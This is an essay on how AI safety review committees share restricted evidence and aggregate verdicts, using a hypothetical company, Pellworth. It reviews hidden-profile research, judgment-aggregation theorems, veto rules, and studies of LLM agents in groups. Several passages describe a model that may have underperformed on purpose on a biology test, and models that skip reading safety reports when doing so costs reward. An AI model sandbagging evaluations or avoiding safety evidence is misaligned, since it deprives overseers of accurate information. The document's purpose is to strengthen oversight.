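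People also defend the view they arrived with. In a 2010 experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told some participants what the other members supposedly preferred. Of these participants, 28% found the best option, compared with 61% of those who were not told. Hearing the preferences lowered performance even when one of them was correct. Another team calculated that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because members judge new facts by how well they fit their first choice.

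A third explanation is that people trust a fact more when others can confirm it. The evidence for this is less direct. In one study, people were more likely to switch to the better option when nobody repeated the common facts. In another, participants rated both their partner and themselves as more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported their own preference. That result concerns agreement with a preference, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having someone else confirm a fact. If the explanation is right, people will tend to trust restricted evidence less, since often no one else in the room can confirm it.

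Conflicting goals don't seem to be the main cause. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the researchers gave all members the same preferences and paid them to serve the common purpose. The groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

### Which remedies worked

Delaying the first vote has some of the clearest support. When Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt had groups meet face to face, 40% found the best option if they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% if they exchanged preferences first. Most groups still missed the best option even when they exchanged facts first.

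Telling group members who knows what also helps. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum in which this improved both the exchange of information and the decision. The general warning that Stasser and Titus gave their students had not been enough, so people seem to need to know whom to ask and about what.

Real disagreement before the discussion can help too. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one, while groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when every member preferred a wrong candidate. Klocke (2007), in *Decision Making in Small Groups*, reports that the groups in this experiment that introduced and repeated more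 information were more likely to choose correctly. The benefit of disagreement conflicts with the earlier result for students who were split between B and C, but that comparison used only 38 groups, and the later experiment is the better test.

Groups also share more information when they believe a task has a correct answer. In the 2009 meta-analysis, the bias towards common facts was weaker for such tasks (0.62) than for matters of judgement (0.86). These figures come partly from comparing different tasks, so they don't show how much a committee would gain just by rewording its question.

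Researchers have tried several other remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Have members rank all the options | More information exchanged and better decisions |
| Have members imagine that their decision has failed and explain why | More information exchanged and better decisions in a hiring task |
| Encourage a norm of independent, critical thought | Better decisions than under a norm of consensus |
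| Appoint a devil's advocate | Better decisions, but more personal conflict |
| Assign each member an option to argue for | More information exchanged, but no better decisions |
| Train members to look out for information | More information exchanged |
| Make the group answer to an outside audience | No improvement |

The last row matters for regulators because making a committee justify itself to outsiders didn't bring out what its members knew, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

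A devil's advocate is less effective than someone who really disagrees. *Uncovering hidden profiles* recommends the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking, and warns that it may help less when the hidden profile is stronger.

### From student groups to a safety review

The failure rates in these experiments aren't estimates of how often safety committees go wrong. The experimenters arranged for the facts everyone held to favor the wrong answer, whereas in an ordinary meeting the shared facts may favor the right one. The participants were usually students, often strangers to one another, with a short task and no stake in the result. Pellworth's heads know their fields and have worked together before. They can also keep their documents in front of them, whereas the students at Miami had to hand in the profiles before they talked.

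Familiarity among members probably helps when they hold different facts. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three try to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when some clues were known to only one member.

Other differences make Pellworth's task harder. A student could read out a good point about candidate A and everyone would understand it, but the head of alignment isn't allowed to read out the transcripts, and even a permitted summary takes some expertise to judge. The student also knew that the fact was about candidate A, but the head of alignment may not know that the transcripts have anything to do with biology, and so may not mention them even when everyone is asked to share what is relevant.

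The explanation that groups overlook facts because few members know them applies best to AI safety decisions, since it requires only unequal access to information and limited time. Secrecy makes access more unequal. The remedies that still apply work without full disclosure, such as identifying who holds which files, withholding preferences and asking pointed questions.

### When the group members are language models

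Pellworth might give each head an AI assistant that reads that head's files and have the assistants confer before the meeting, which would be a hidden-profile task for the assistants.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to send evacuees. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready, that a tunnel leads to East Town, where volunteers are waiting, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another knows that a dam is about to release water, a third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked it. The right choice is North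 Hill, which also has a driveway.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups whose members held different facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1%. Models that were better at solving the tasks alone were not reliably better in groups. On three of the tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, and of GPT-4.1 groups from 0.8% to 23.3%.

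More discussion and more agents didn't solve the problem. With GPT-4.1, accuracy peaked at 15 rounds of discussion and then fell. Discussion improved accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Instructing one agent to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

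Li and colleagues then compared different ways of running the discussion on 18 tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises what the others have said | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

These models failed almost entirely because they did not share all the facts. If the calculation about first preferences is right, many human groups would still fail even after sharing everything.

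The third procedure is the most useful for Pellworth because it doesn't require full disclosure. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts that matter to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. But the agents were free to share any fact they had, so the result doesn't show how well the procedure works when a rule forbids sharing the most important one.

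The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But *Consilience* (August 2026), which proposes another way to control communication between agents, still calls the existing methods partial solutions. It says that some of them work well when agents share most of the available information.

Groups of models can also fail when every member sees the same evidence. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, showed 14 models collections of truthful posts about news events, arranged to suggest a claim that the posts didn't establish. In one case, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports of hostages, and the agents concluded that there were 13 hostages.

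Across 1,090 such claims, 12 of the 14 models accepted more than 65%. The posts did not support these claims, though the claims were not necessarily false. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote among five runs of the same model, acceptance was still between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. Another model, acting as judge with access to the posts and all five reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

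Five runs of one model reading the same posts are not really five independent opinions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. It worked better to check whether any single post directly established the claim. When Hu and colleagues gave agents the result of such a check, the agents' decisions became more accurate by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. An assistant could make the same mistake with reports from Pellworth's teams, even though they aren't trying to mislead anyone. It might read "the model scored poorly" and "the filters held" and conclude that an expert could get no help.

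An assistant may also fail to open a file. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models decide whether to deploy a system, with the option of reading a safety report first. Claude Opus 4.8 read it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four always looked at the evidence when doing so lost them no points. When looking lost them 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful deployment, the rates fell to between 18% and 72%. These models worked alone and played for points, but a company that uses an assistant in a review should tell it which files to read and check that it has read them.

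### An order for Pellworth's review meeting

Nobody has tested the following sequence of steps as a whole, but most of the steps adapt remedies that worked separately. The sequence doesn't require anyone to open a restricted file.

1. **List who holds what.** A week before the meeting, the integrator circulates a list of all the evidence, including the restricted files, with the names of those who have read each one. The heads then know whom to ask.

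2. **Collect verdicts in private.** Each head writes down a verdict, the strongest fact against it, and what would change their mind. Only the integrator reads these. If all four heads lean the same way, the integrator invites someone who really disagrees, such as an engineer or the outside evaluator, and doesn't ask a head to pretend.

3. **Ask questions that have answers.** "Is the model safe enough?" is a matter of judgement. The agenda should begin with questions such as "Did the model do its best on the biology test?" and "Did both filters face the same attacks?"

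4. **Hear the unshared facts first.** Each head presents what only their team knows, including at least one fact that counts against release. For restricted evidence, they use the agreed summary. Nobody gives an overall view yet, and the chair, who favours release, speaks last. A clerk keeps every fact on a screen so that a fact with only one holder doesn't disappear when the conversation moves on.

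5. **Question one another.** The heads go through the assumptions on their teams' forms that nobody has confirmed, and ask about any that the forms missed. If the head of capability asks whether anyone has seen the model underperform, the head of alignment can answer yes, even if the transcripts had not seemed relevant until then.

6. **Imagine that the release has failed.** The chair asks everyone to suppose that, six months later, an expert has used the model to design a new weapon. Each head writes down how it happened before anyone speaks. The head of safeguards might write that the filters missed a topic, and the head of capability that the test score was too low.

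7. **Compare all the options.** Each head privately ranks full release, release to selected customers, a delay for more tests, and no release. This stops the meeting from treating release as the default that somebody has to defeat.

8. **Open the verdicts.** The integrator reads out the original verdicts beside the new rankings, and any head who has changed their mind explains which fact changed it. If nobody has changed their mind although the transcripts have come up, the chair asks each head how they took them into account. Only then does the committee vote.

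Before the meeting, Pellworth can use AI assistants to look for connections between the files that each assistant is allowed to read. Each assistant should list the facts it found and where it found them, and mark any conclusion that no single passage establishes. The heads can then check those conclusions. The assistants shouldn't have a vote, and the chair shouldn't treat agreement among several copies of one model as further evidence.

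## Turning several verdicts into one

By the end of Pellworth's review meeting, the signatories have told one another what the secrecy rules allow, and each has reached a verdict. Pellworth still needs a rule for turning those verdicts into one answer, and different rules can give different answers from the same verdicts.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the board's safety committee has three directors, who have all read the same file. In this simplified example, they agree that the model is safe enough if and only if two sub-claims are true: the safeguards hold, and security holds.

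| | Do the safeguards hold? | Does security hold? | Is the model safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of two directors out of three accepts each sub-claim, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The majority's views are therefore inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

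Legal scholars noticed this problem first, in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges can divide on these questions as the directors do. Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on each question and derives its ruling from the results, so the defendant is liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the court counts only the judges' overall verdicts, and the defendant is not liable. Pellworth's directors would approve the model under the premise-based procedure and reject it under the conclusion-based one.

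With more sub-claims, a group can even approve something that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker answers no to a different question, so all three oppose the plan, but every question passes by two votes to one.

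Pellworth's release committee could do the same with its four sub-claims. Suppose each head doubts their own team's sub-claim and takes the other three on trust. On each sub-claim, the three heads who haven't read the evidence outvote the one who has, so all four pass and the committee approves a model that none of its members thinks is safe.

The contradiction can also build up over several meetings. A committee might accept in March that the safeguards hold, accept in May that security holds, and then reject the release in July, each time by a majority. Nobody would notice the conflict without comparing the three sets of minutes.

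### Why changing the majority doesn't help

A committee might hope to avoid the dilemma by requiring two-thirds of the votes, or some other number. List and Pettit proved that this can't work in general. They assume that each member's views are complete, consistent and deductively closed, and they require the same of the group's views:

- **Complete:** for every claim on the agenda, the group accepts either the claim or its negation.
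- **Consistent:** the group never accepts both.
- **Deductively closed:** the group accepts any claim on the agenda that follows from others it has accepted.

They then place three conditions on the voting rule:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member is rational in the sense above.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which view.
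- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. No voting rule for such a group can meet the three conditions and always produce complete, consistent and deductively closed views.

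The directors' votes are almost enough to prove the result. Anonymity and systematicity imply that the committee's answer on a claim depends only on how many directors support it, so any two claims with equal support must get the same answer. The claims "the safeguards hold", "security holds" and "they do not both hold" have two supporters each, so the committee must accept all three or none.

The committee would contradict itself by accepting all three. If it accepts none, it has not accepted "they do not both hold", so by completeness it must accept "they both hold". But that implies that each safeguard holds, which the committee has declined to accept.

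Suppose there are only two directors, and one accepts both sub-claims while the other accepts just one. The claim that both hold and its negation then have one supporter each, so the committee must either accept both, which is inconsistent, or accept neither, which is incomplete. The argument extends to committees of any size by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both sub-claims and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to every claim in the argument, so claims that had equal support still do.

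The proof never mentions how many votes a claim needs, which is why a different threshold is no way out.

### What each way out gives up

A committee can avoid this problem only by dropping one of the requirements. The table shows how the three directors would decide under each rule if their views stayed the same.

| Rule | What it gives up | Result for the three directors |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | Systematicity, because votes on the conclusion don't count | Approve |
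| Conclusion-based procedure | Systematicity, and completeness on the sub-claims | Reject |
| Single decider | Anonymity | Approve if A decides, reject if B or C does |
| Specialists decide only their own sub-claim | Anonymity and systematicity | Depends on who specialises in what |
| Unanimity on every claim | Completeness | No answer on any claim |
| Discussion until the views fit together | Universal domain | No answer until somebody changes their mind |

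List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* calls the version with specialists the distributed premise-based procedure. Its result can depend on who specializes in what. If Director B decides about the safeguards and Director C about security, both say yes and the committee approves the model, although B and C each think it is unsafe. If they swap roles, both say no and the committee rejects it.

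Unanimity suits sign-off because a release that nobody has approved doesn't go ahead, so Pellworth can accept a vote that produces no decision. List objects to unanimity more generally because it often produces none, and a group asked for advice usually has to give some answer. A slightly weaker rule also guarantees consistency. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k claims, counting a claim and its negation as one, will be consistent if it accepts only claims with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. Pellworth's heads have four sub-claims and a conclusion, so they would need more than 80%, which in a committee of four means everyone.

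Discussion resolves the dilemma if the members could then be arranged in a single line so that, on every claim, all those in favour are on one side and all those against are on the other. If their number is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority. That person's views are consistent, so the majority's are too. However, a chair who presses for this kind of agreement may get it from people who have merely stopped objecting.

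The premise-based procedure also has weaknesses. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that its result can depend on how finely the group divides the question. Suppose one director trusts only the filter on customers' questions, another trusts only the filter on the model's answers, and a third trusts neither. If they vote on each filter separately, they reject both, but if they vote on whether at least one filter works, they agree by two to one that it does. Whoever writes the agenda could therefore decide the result by choosing how to divide the question.

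A member can also vote strategically. Suppose Director B thinks the safeguards hold but security doesn't, and sees that the committee is about to approve the model. B can block approval by voting no on the safeguards as well, which defeats that sub-claim. The minutes then record a doubt about the safeguards that B never had, and a team may spend weeks trying to address it. The conclusion-based procedure gives B no reason to do this, but it leaves no record of what the directors thought was wrong.

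### When specialists overrule everyone

When each team has its own evidence, letting specialists decide can commit the group to a conclusion that every member rejects. Dietrich and List (2004) give an example in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*. Half of an expert committee has the final say on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a threshold, and the other half on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming. Each half says yes to its own question and no to the other's. The committee must therefore accept that there will be global warming, although every member has concluded that there won't.

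They prove that this problem is general. If the claims on the agenda are connected closely enough, no rule can at once handle every combination of rational views, give two people the final say on different claims, respect every unanimous verdict, and stay consistent. A similar result holds when the two people have vetoes instead, as long as the group must also reach a verdict on every claim.

The conflict disappears if members defer to the specialists. In the carbon dioxide example, each half of the committee could adopt the other half's answer before forming an overall view, and everyone would then accept the conclusion. Deferring is sensible when the sub-claims are separate. Pellworth's head of capability, for example, has no evidence about the penetration test and no good reason to disagree with the head of security about it.

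But deference is a mistake when the person deferring has evidence that the specialist lacks. The head of alignment has transcripts that undermine the biology score. If the head of capability has the final say on what the model is capable of, the head of alignment's vote on that question doesn't count, even though it is the only one based on the transcripts.

Pellworth already asks the alignment team, on its forms, whether the model did its best on the biology test. It can make this a separate sub-claim and give the alignment team the final say on it. The capability team would then decide only what the score implies assuming the model did its best.

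Even when every sub-claim passes, Pellworth should hold a final vote on the overall claim, because the heads may all have noticed a danger that no sub-claim covers. If they all vote no, the committee shouldn't approve the model until it has found out why.

### How accurate the procedures are

A consistent answer can still be wrong. Comparisons of accuracy usually start from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right about a claim, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

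Suppose a safety claim has three sub-claims. Nine generalists vote on all three, and each generalist is right 60% of the time, whether a sub-claim is true or false. The majority is right about any one sub-claim 73% of the time and about all three 39% of the time (0.733³).

Now divide the same nine people into three panels of three, each specialising in one sub-claim, and suppose that this makes them right 80% of the time. The majority of a panel is right with probability

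0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

so all three panels are right 72% of the time (0.896³). The panels are smaller, but the gain in expertise more than makes up for it.

The overall figure hides a difference between two kinds of error, refusing a safe model and approving an unsafe one.

| Procedure | Approves a model when all three sub-claims are true | Approves a model when one sub-claim is false |
|---|---|---|
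| Nine generalists, conclusion-based | 3% | 0.5% |
| Nine generalists, premise-based | 39% | 14% |
| Three specialist panels | 72% | 8% |

The specialists do better than the premise-based generalists on both measures. The conclusion-based procedure approves the fewest unsafe models, but only because it approves almost nothing. When all three sub-claims are true, a generalist accepts all of them only 22% of the time (0.6³), so a majority rarely votes to approve.

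Specialising is worthwhile even if it improves accuracy only a little. With nine people and three sub-claims, the panels outperform the generalists once specialists are right about 66% of the time. List gives a similar figure, 66.8%, for a group of 51. But Pellworth has only one head for each sub-claim. If three single specialists are each right 80% of the time, all three are right only 51% of the time, which is still better than the nine generalists but far below the panels. It would therefore help if two colleagues with access to the same files judged the sub-claim separately before the head votes.

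These figures assume that people voting on the same sub-claim make errors independently, and that errors about one sub-claim don't make errors about another more or less likely. If three specialists learned their methods from the same person and read the same flawed test, they might always be wrong together. A panel of three would then be no better than one specialist, and the 72% would fall to 51%. Generalists have the same problem, especially if they all wait for the most senior person to speak.

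Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures when the conclusion requires two sub-claims to be true. Their example is a university department deciding whether a colleague is good enough at both teaching and research to get tenure. Under their independence assumptions, the premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the right answer *for the right reasons*. If most members are each right about both sub-claims, then a majority is right about each sub-claim. The reverse isn't true, because different people may make up the two majorities.

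If only the final answer matters, the conclusion-based procedure can do better when the committee is small, its members are not very competent, and the conclusion is seldom true. A voter can then reject an unsafe model for a mistaken reason, such as doubting sound safeguards while trusting security that has failed. Bovens and Rabinowicz still find the premise-based procedure preferable in most cases, as the full version of their study, *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), reports.

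Their formulas give the following results for three signatories who are each right 60% of the time about each of two sub-claims. If each sub-claim has a 50% chance of being true, the conclusion-based procedure gives the right answer 73% of the time and the premise-based procedure 71%. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the figures fall to 40% and 49%.

But in the 50% case, a committee that rejected every model without reading the file would be right 75% of the time, and in the 90% case, one that approved every model would be right 81% of the time. Counting correct answers therefore isn't enough to choose a release rule. Pellworth also has to decide how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

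### Veto against majority

If an overall claim is true only when every sub-claim is true, giving each specialist the final say on one sub-claim gives each of them a veto. The alternative is to stop a release only if several teams object.

Suppose each of four teams raises a false alarm about a sound model 5% of the time. A flawed model comes along, and only one team has the evidence that could reveal the flaw. That team detects it 80% of the time, while the other three still object 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. If all these chances are independent, a single veto stops the flawed model with probability

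1 − (0.2 × 0.95³) ≈ 83%.

It also blocks a safe model with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Stops a flawed model if one team can see the flaw | Stops a flawed model if all four can see it | Blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (a veto) | 83% | 99.8% | 19% |
| Two | 12% | 97% | 1.4% |
| Three | 0.6% | 82% | 0.05% |

If only one team can see the flaw, its discovery is almost useless when stopping the release takes a majority of three objections. Even when two objections are enough, nearly nine in ten flawed models are still released, because the second objection has to come from a team that can't see the flaw but is worried about something else.

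If instead all four teams have evidence of the flaw and each independently detects it 80% of the time, requiring two objections stops 97% of flawed models and blocks very few safe ones. Letting any one team veto would raise the share of flawed models stopped by less than three percentage points, but would block 19% of safe models. Requiring a second objection is therefore better when the teams' evidence overlaps, and a veto is better when it is complementary.

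Whether the veto is worthwhile also depends on how common flawed models are. Suppose one model in 50 has a flaw that only one team can see. A veto is then better than requiring two objections if releasing a flawed model does at least 12 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A flaw that could help someone make a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but one that sometimes makes the model rude to customers may not.

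### Pressure on whoever holds the veto

With the same numbers, out of 1,000 models, the teams' vetoes would block about 17 of the 20 flawed ones and about 182 of the 980 safe ones. About 11 out of every 12 blocked models would therefore be safe.

This makes it tempting for others to persuade veto holders to keep quiet, and for veto holders to keep quiet on their own. If every team suppressed half its alarms, both true and false, the veto would stop only 44% of flawed models and still block nearly 10% of safe ones. Secrecy adds to the pressure, because a team's head may not be allowed to explain an objection to the colleagues whose launch it delays.

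Protecting veto holders from dismissal helps, but the company can also make a veto less drastic. At Pellworth, an objection could pause the release while someone with access to the evidence investigates. The objecting head would name the sub-claim in doubt and the finding that would settle it. If investigations cleared nine out of ten false alarms, vetoes would permanently block only about 2% of safe models.

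The investigator must not be someone responsible for meeting the launch date, because that person might dismiss a real alarm. If the investigation is inconclusive, the pause should continue. Otherwise the chief executive could get around any veto by waiting for an inconclusive report.

Each veto should also be limited to a definite subject. The head of security knows more than anyone else at Pellworth about weight theft but has no special knowledge of biology. A team head with a concern outside their own subject should be able to make another team answer it, but not to block the release alone.

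### Weighting experts by their record

Some of Pellworth's disagreements are about quantities, such as how many attacks will get past both filters in the first month. A yes-or-no vote records little of what the experts think about such questions. Structured expert judgement is a family of methods for collecting and combining their estimates.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, a coordinator shows them a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But experts who see that most others gave a low estimate may move towards it, which produces agreement without new evidence. The coordinator should therefore share the reasons before the numbers, as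 in the review meeting.

Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by how accurate they have been. The experts first answer calibration questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon find out. The supplement to *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes a typical format, where experts give a low, a middle and a high figure for each quantity (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles). Over 20 questions, the truth should lie between an accurate expert's low and high figures about 18 times. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about that often and are narrow enough to be informative.

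Colson and Cooke looked at 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate on such questions. Weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results overall than weighting them equally. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, it did better in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weighting. Tests on the quantities the clients wanted to know are rarely possible.

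For yes-or-no questions there is an exact rule. If voters' errors are independent and a voter is right with probability r, List notes that the best weight for that voter is proportional to

log(r / (1 − r)).

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, so one of the stronger voters should outweigh five of the weaker ones, but not six.

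Pellworth could write calibration questions about its earlier releases, such as how many successful attacks customers reported in the first month. But it has no comparable record for disasters, and a head who predicts ordinary attacks well may predict rare ones badly. A weight based on past accuracy also doesn't reflect who has read which file. The head of security might have the best record in the company and still know nothing about the alignment team's transcripts. So these methods are most useful when several people have evidence about the same quantity.

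### Lessons from co-authored papers

Scientific teams also have to decide what to say together. Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, argue that a team doesn't have to believe everything it reports as a group, so not every author has to agree with every claim. They recommend that a majority of a paper's authors support each claim, and that the team not publish if the majority's claims contradict one another or leave out something that follows from them. They say that each claim in their own article has the support of at least two of the three of them.

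This avoids List and Pettit's theorem by giving up universal domain, because some combinations of views lead to no paper at all. Bright and colleagues consider such failures to publish normal in science. When the CDF collaboration at Fermilab reported possible signs of new physics in 2008, nearly a third of its roughly 600 scientists refused to sign the paper.

The rule would give Pellworth a useful warning. If the directors vote on both sub-claims and on the conclusion, the clash between the results shows that they disagree about something the approval depends on. They can then postpone the decision and ask Director B what is wrong with security and Director C what is wrong with the safeguards. A committee that used only one of the two procedures might not notice the clash.

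Bright and colleagues reject special voting rights for experts. They think experts should influence decisions through discussion, where they can explain the evidence or colleagues can choose to defer to them. If neither happens, the expert should have one vote like everyone else. This rule is reasonable for scientists who can show one another their data, but much less reasonable at Pellworth, where the head of alignment may have a decisive reason for doubt and lose the vote because secrecy rules forbid explaining it.

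They also consider unanimity too strict for large collaborations, where no one can assess every part of the work. But errors in a paper can be corrected, and other scientists will test its claims before much depends on them. A release committee has less chance to correct a mistake, so it has more reason to let one informed member stop a release.

### Matching the rule to the evidence

*The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation* argues that the best voting rule depends on how a group discusses the matter before voting, and vice versa. How the evidence is divided matters for the same reason, since it determines what each vote adds to the others.

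| How the evidence is divided | Suitable rule | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| All the signatories have read the same evidence. | Vote on each sub-claim and derive the conclusion; require two objections to stop the release. | Collect the votes separately, and compare the result with a vote on the conclusion. |
| Each team has the evidence for one sub-claim. | Let each team decide its own sub-claim, so that each has a veto. | Have several members of a team judge separately, and protect whoever objects. |
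| One team's evidence undermines another team's conclusion. | Turn the assumption that connects them into a separate sub-claim, and let the team with the evidence decide it. | Look for such connections before fixing the agenda. |
| Several experts have evidence about the same quantity. | Combine their estimates, weighted by past accuracy where there is a record. | Don't count one shared source as several opinions. |
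| Nobody may tell the signatories what the evidence supports. | Withhold approval of any claim that depends on it. | Don't treat a vote as a substitute for checking. |

Pellworth's three directors read the same file, so they can use the rule in the first row, but the release committee needs the rules in the second and third. It should therefore vote on five sub-claims, the original four plus the claim that the model did its best on the biology test. The alignment team can't accept the fifth, so the committee doesn't approve the release, even if the other three heads would have voted for it.

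## Recording a decision and reopening it

Pellworth's release committee has declined to approve the model for general release because the alignment team couldn't confirm that the model did its best on the biology test. Suppose the committee then considers a 90-day trial with 30 business customers that Pellworth has vetted. For the trial, Pellworth assumes that the model could help an expert devise a new weapon and sets its filters to block all advanced biology and chemistry, so the case for the trial doesn't depend on the biology score. All four heads approve the trial, the board's safety committee lets it go ahead, and the chief executive signs.

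After 90 days, someone will have to decide whether to extend the trial, and by then some of the people who approved it may have left. Their successors will need to know exactly what the company accepted and what would have counted against it.

### A record for Pellworth's trial

| Entry | What Pellworth writes down |
|---|---|
| Decision | June 9: release to all paying customers refused. Trial with 30 named customers approved until September 7. |
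| Claim accepted | The model is safe enough for this trial, even if it could help an expert devise a new biological or chemical weapon. |
| Version | The April version, with exact version numbers for the model and both filters |
| Conditions | The weights stay on Pellworth's servers. Customers can't connect the model to their own software. Both filters block all advanced biology and chemistry. |
| Who saw which evidence | Transcripts: three members of the alignment team. Penetration-test report: the security team. Working attacks on the filters: the safeguards team. |
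| Who relied on whom | Every other signatory relied on the head of security for the penetration test and on the head of safeguards for the filter tests. Nobody relied on the biology score. |
| Dissent | The head of capability voted for the trial but wanted ten customers, because staff may not keep up with flagged conversations from 30. |
| Findings that void the approval | Anyone gets expert-level help with biology or chemistry past both filters. Engineers retrain the model or change a filter. A customer connects the model to other software. Someone gains unlogged access to the weights. |
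| Who looks for them | Safeguards for the first three, security for the last |

The record lists separately who read a file and who relied on it, because an error in the file affects both groups. If the contractor withdraws its penetration-test report, Pellworth can see at once that every signatory relied on it. If someone discredits the biology score, the trial can continue.

A later reader can check the claim in the dissent entry. Pellworth can count the flagged conversations that nobody has read and find out within weeks whether the head of capability was right. The record should also include the verdicts the heads wrote before the meeting.

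Nobody should edit the record after the vote. If an entry turns out to be wrong, Pellworth can add a dated correction, so a reviewer can still see what information the signatories had when they voted. If an entry is restricted, other readers should at least be able to see that it exists and who may read it.

People have to be able to recognise a finding that voids the decision. It should be described in specific terms, such as "engineers change a filter", because people can argue about whether "the risk increases materially", especially if their bonuses depend on the trial. The company also needs to agree in advance what happens while people are still investigating a possible finding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for research at OpenAI. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary,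 it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that there is a danger.

If Pellworth lets any head suspend an approval, it could set a similar deadline.

### Expiry and triggers

An approval without an end date lasts until somebody objects, and people seldom reread a decision that seems to be working. Pellworth's trial stops on September 7 unless the committee approves more time, so anyone who wants to continue it has to make the case again.

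OpenAI reviews its risk decisions for models that fall under the EU's AI Act both on a schedule and when certain events occur. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's risks, it does a new risk assessment and then updates the model's safety report. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. It may also run a lighter set of tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

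Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The first of these exceptions would fit Pellworth badly. If the alignment team found its transcripts five months after a release, only Pellworth's knowledge of the model's capabilities would have changed, not the capabilities themselves. The general rule about undermined grounds should cover this case if somebody connects the transcripts with the report. The exception for a coming release is also questionable, because customers may keep using the older model. Updating a report also doesn't by itself withdraw an approval, and OpenAI's framework doesn't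 specify whether a model stays in use while the company reassesses it.

Anthropic revisits earlier decisions in its next Risk Report. There it must discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report, including temporary lapses, and how they affected overall risk. For internal deployments that began between reports, Anthropic must explain how it decided to deploy and whether that decision still seems reasonable given important new information.

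A decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, even if the company should now reverse it. A good record helps reviewers judge these two questions separately. Without one, they can easily mistake what they know now for what the signatories should have known then.

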